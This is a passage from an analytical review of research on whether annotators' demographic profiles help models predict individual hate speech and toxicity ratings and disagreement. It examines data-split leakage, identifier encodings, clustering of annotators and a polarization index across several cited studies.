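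Cai and Zafarani (2026), in *When Does Demographic Information Help?*, found small gains from demographic information in a larger pool of annotators. They used the Measuring Hate Speech corpus and held out both comments and annotators for testing. Their system first predicts the answer from the text, then lets demographics change that prediction mainly when the text leaves it uncertain. They measured AUC, the probability (given here as a percentage) that a system scores a randomly chosen "hateful" answer above a randomly chosen "not hateful" one. With one language model, AUC rose from 87.07 to 87.39.

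The same method raised AUC in POPQUORN from 71.55 to 75.71, a gain thirteen times as large. Cai and Zafarani suggest that POPQUORN leaves more room for demographics because its builders favored comments likely to divide people. But in POPQUORN they held back only comments for testing, because holding back annotators would have left too little data. The same 262 people therefore appeared in training and testing, and the system could have recognized some of them by their profiles. This was not possible in the dataset with the small gain, so it could help explain the difference.

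Cai and Zafarani also ran a test that separates disagreement between annotators from differences between items. They took two people who had given opposite answers to the same comment and checked whether the system gave a higher probability of "hateful" to the one who had chosen it. Because both people rated the same comment, the system can't do well just by predicting the consensus. It did better with real demographic profiles than with shuffled ones, so demographics contain some information about who will call a comment hateful. In the hate speech corpus, where the annotators were new, this is evidence for group patterns, although the small change in AUC suggests they are weak.

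The gains also varied with how the data was split. Cai and Zafarani split the hate speech corpus in 1,400 ways. Demographics tended to help more when annotators agreed about the training comments. If the data kept an "unclear" label, demographics also tended to help more when annotators disagreed about the test comments. In one favorable split, real profiles raised AUC from 64.73 to 66.01, whereas shuffled profiles lowered it to 64.54. Someone predicting disagreement in practice can't choose such a split, because they don't know in advance which new comments people will disagree about.

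### Why identifiers helped one model and hurt another

Fleisig, Abebe and Klein (2023) reported a much larger benefit from demographics in *When the Majority is Wrong*. They trained a language model on the 0-to-4 ratings that Kumar and colleagues collected. Each input was a plain English description of the annotator, followed by the comment. The description could include demographics, such as age, race, politics and the importance of religion. It could also include survey answers, such as which kinds of websites the person used and whether the person thought toxic comments were a problem. The model is now several generations old, so the differences between inputs matter more than the size of its errors.

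| Information given to the model | Average error for individual ratings |
|---|---|
| Comment only | 0.88 |
| Comment and identifier | 0.92 |
| Comment and demographics | 0.79 |
| Comment and survey answers | 0.79 |
| Comment, demographics and identifier | 0.85 |
| Comment, demographics and survey answers | 0.69 |
| All of the above | 0.74 |

Adding identifiers made every version of Fleisig and colleagues' model worse, but it greatly improved Jury Learning, an earlier system that Gordon and colleagues built in 2022 and tested on the same dataset. Fleisig and colleagues report that adding identifiers to demographics lowered Jury Learning's average error from 0.81 to 0.61. With comparable demographics, adding identifiers raised their own model's error from 0.77 to 0.80.

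The two systems represent a person differently. According to *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025), Jury Learning gives each annotator an embedding, a list of numbers that training adjusts to fit the person's ratings. The system then combines this list with similar lists for the text and the annotator's groups. The annotator's list can come to represent a pattern such as being severe about threats but relaxed about swearing. Fleisig and colleagues instead wrote each annotator's identifier number as text in front of the description. The digits don't show whether two people have similar views, and the model had only about 20 comments per person to learn what each number meant. Fleisig and colleagues offer a similar explanation, that their model makes better use of meaningful text than of arbitrary categories.

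An annotator's ID number, given to a model as text, can still help under better conditions. It greatly improved the predictions of the model that Orlikowski and colleagues trained in 2025, which was much larger and used data from annotators who had given an average of 41 to 350 ratings each.

The dataset Fleisig and colleagues used had no annotator identifiers, so they assigned one to each distinct combination of demographic and survey answers. The identifier and the full description therefore distinguish exactly the same people, and fewer than 9 percent of the combinations belonged to more than one person. Yet the errors were 0.92 with the identifier and 0.69 with the description. The description's advantage must come from its words, which let the model apply what it learns about one person to others with similar answers. That would be evidence for shared patterns.

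But most descriptions fit only one annotator, so they could also help the model recognize that person. Fleisig and colleagues held back 5,000 of about 107,600 comments for the test. If they chose these at random, nearly every annotator in the test also appeared in training. Their experiment can't separate the effect of shared patterns from the effect of recognizing individuals. Repeating it with annotators who weren't in the training data would show how much of the improvement remains.

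Training problems may also have affected the scores. The model's error was 0.88 when it received only the comment, but rose to 1.0 when the annotator's gender was added. The error also rose when only political leaning was added. As with Wan and colleagues' whole-panel predictions, extra information shouldn't make a model this much worse, so the training probably went badly. Training problems can therefore change the error by about 0.1, as much as the whole improvement from demographics. The 0.19 improvement from demographics and survey answers together is harder to explain this way.

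The best single predictor was whether the annotator thought toxic comments were a problem. A model with only this opinion, race and social media use matched the one with full demographics, at 0.79. In the 15-post study, beliefs also predicted ratings better than race or gender did. *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (2024) defends perspectivism but says demographic differences explain only part of the disagreement. It lists gender and education among the traits that often predict little, and recommends looking for other causes.

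### Predicting averages instead of people

Group membership may still help predict average answers. In a large panel, individual reactions mostly cancel out, while differences shared across the group remain. If 60 percent of one group and 50 percent of another would object to a comment, knowing a person's group hardly helps predict their answer, but comparing panels of several hundred people from each group would reliably show the difference.

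Wang and colleagues used this argument to explain why earlier studies conflict. They asked language models to predict each annotator's yes-or-no answer in DICES, D3CODE and POPQUORN, with or without a demographic profile. Models given only instructions, with no further training, predicted individual answers with 58.7 percent accuracy without profiles and at most 58.9 percent with them, averaging the accuracy for yes and no answers. The researchers also averaged the predictions for each item and compared them with the share of annotators who had called it offensive. Adding profiles reduced the squared error of these averages from 0.191 to 0.128.

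However, some of this improvement could occur even if the profiles contained no useful information. A model without profiles receives the same input for every annotator, so it tends to give them all the same answer. Suppose 30 percent of annotators call a comment offensive. If the model answers "no" for everyone, its predicted share of "yes" answers is zero, and the squared error of that share is 0.09. A model that answered "yes" at random 30 percent of the time would have an error close to zero without using any information about the annotators. Adding profiles makes the input differ between annotators, which can make the answers vary too. Shuffling the profiles among the annotators, as Cai and Zafarani did, would show how much of the improvement depends on giving the model the right profile for each person.

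A similar problem affects a recent result on DICES. *Learning Who Disagrees* (Shetty, Weerasooriya and colleagues, 2026) describes DiADEM, a system that learns how much weight to give each demographic trait. It outperformed both language-model judges and other neural networks on DICES and on a dataset of political offense. Its predictions of how much annotators would disagree on DICES correlated at 0.75 with how much they did. It gave race and age the largest weights.

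The correlation is high, but it doesn't measure how much demographics contributed. In DICES-350, the same 104 people rated every conversation, so the makeup of the panel can't by itself explain why some conversations caused more disagreement than others. The differences must come from the conversations, or from how particular people reacted to them. A system could learn to predict much of this variation from the text. The weights don't measure the contribution of demographics either, because they rank the traits against one another, and race could rank first even if all the traits together added little. DiADEM's result is good evidence that disagreement in DICES is predictable, but weaker evidence that demographic groups cause it.

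### Clusters of annotators with similar answers

Researchers can also start from the answers and look for people who judge alike, whatever their declared identities. Cucco, Fontanella and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Multi-Rater Behavior with Bayesian Nonparametric MIRT*, had ten people label the same 3,000 Italian social media comments about immigration as racist or not. This crossed design has far more items than DICES-350 but a tenth as many annotators. The number of comments an annotator called racist ranged from 379 to 1,575. The ten annotators unanimously labeled 23.8 percent of the comments not racist and 5.2 percent racist.

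The analysis uses item response theory, like the Measuring Hate Speech corpus, but it allows more than one scale of severity:

> probability of "racist" = Φ(sensitivity × comment's severity on the annotator's scale − threshold)

The function Φ turns any number into a probability, with 0 becoming 50 percent. Severity averages 0. The annotator with the highest threshold, 2.03, would call a comment of average severity racist only 2 percent of the time, while the one with the lowest, −0.12, would do so 55 percent of the time. Sensitivity is how sharply an annotator's answers change as severity increases.

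This model assigns each annotator to a cluster with its own severity score for every comment, whereas a multilevel model with only item and annotator baselines would give everyone the same scale. The clustering model estimates the number of clusters from the data, using a Dirichlet process prior, which allows any number of clusters.

It found two clusters, with six and four members. Both contain people with high and low thresholds, so the clusters don't simply separate strict people from lenient ones. They rank the comments differently, although their severity scores have a correlation of 0.60. If the scores follow bell curves, this implies that about 30 percent of comments are above average in severity for one cluster and below average for the other. The comments they disagreed on contained more political words and read more like opinion than news.

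Cucco and colleagues report that all ten annotators had similar demographic backgrounds, so the clusters can't be matched to different declared identities here. People who would fall into the same demographic group can still disagree in a consistent way, and in a dataset that recorded only demographics, this disagreement would be unexplained variation.

It is less certain that the clusters represent two viewpoints, because the model must place each person wholly in one cluster. Even if all ten people had somewhat different outlooks, some pairs would be more alike than others, and the model could divide this continuous variation into groups. With 3,000 comments, the similarities are unlikely to be due to chance in the choice of comments, but they may still depend on which ten people the researchers happened to recruit.

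The clusters could also come from different readings of the instructions. If six people took "racist" to include any hostility toward immigrants, and four reserved it for remarks about race or ethnicity, the model would find two scales, even though the four might dislike hostile remarks about immigrants just as much. The two readings would differ on political comments about immigration in particular. Discussion could also produce clusters, because annotators who talked about the work with one another would come to answer alike.

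Cucco and colleagues compared a model that allowed the clusters' scores to be correlated with one that didn't, and the first fitted much better. This shows that the clusters have a good deal in common, but it doesn't test whether two scales describe the answers better than one. Researchers could check the clusters by fitting the model to half of the comments and seeing whether the same people cluster together in the other half. DICES-350 would allow a more informative test because it has ten times as many annotators and records their race, gender and age. Researchers could find clusters in half of the conversations, check whether they reappear in the rest, and compare them with the demographic groups.

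### Measures of polarization

The polarization measure that Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos use to compare declared groups with random ones is 0 when the answers to an item form a single peak and approaches 1 when they form two separate peaks. Five ratings of 1, 2, 2, 2 and 3 have one peak, while ratings of 0, 0, 4, 4 and 4 have two. Averaged over the items that divide people, it gives an index for each group:

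> index = (polarization within the group − polarization within random groups) / (1 − polarization within random groups)

If a group's average is 0.30 and the random average is 0.20, the index is 0.125. By this formula, a positive index means that the group's members disagree with each other more than random annotators do. The accompanying explanation gives the opposite interpretation, that the members agree with each other and disagree with outsiders.

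The results for DICES-350 favor the formula. The index is 0.066 for Asian annotators and −0.043 for Black annotators. In the same dataset, Prabhakaran and colleagues found unusually low agreement among Asian women and relatively high agreement among Black women, which is consistent with a positive index meaning disagreement within the group.

The sign of the index affects one of Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos's main conclusions, that very religious annotators agree with each other and nonreligious ones don't. For the comments Kumar and colleagues collected, the index is 0.049 for people who consider religion very important and −0.080 for those who don't. If the formula is right, very religious people disagree with each other more than nonreligious people do.

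A simpler explanation for these figures is that some groups rate more strictly. In the same dataset, the index is also positive for parents, for people who have been targets of similar comments and for people who haven't seen such comments before. Kumar and colleagues found that all of these groups call more comments toxic than their counterparts. Most comments have low ratings, so a lenient group's answers form one peak at the bottom of the scale. A stricter group gives more high ratings, which makes a second peak more likely even if the group has no distinct viewpoint.

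Each of these comments also has only five ratings, divided among the groups, but Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos estimate that the measure needs about 20 per item to become stable. Two or three answers can easily form separate peaks by chance. The comparison with random groups corrects for this on average, but so few answers still aren't good evidence of camps on any one comment.
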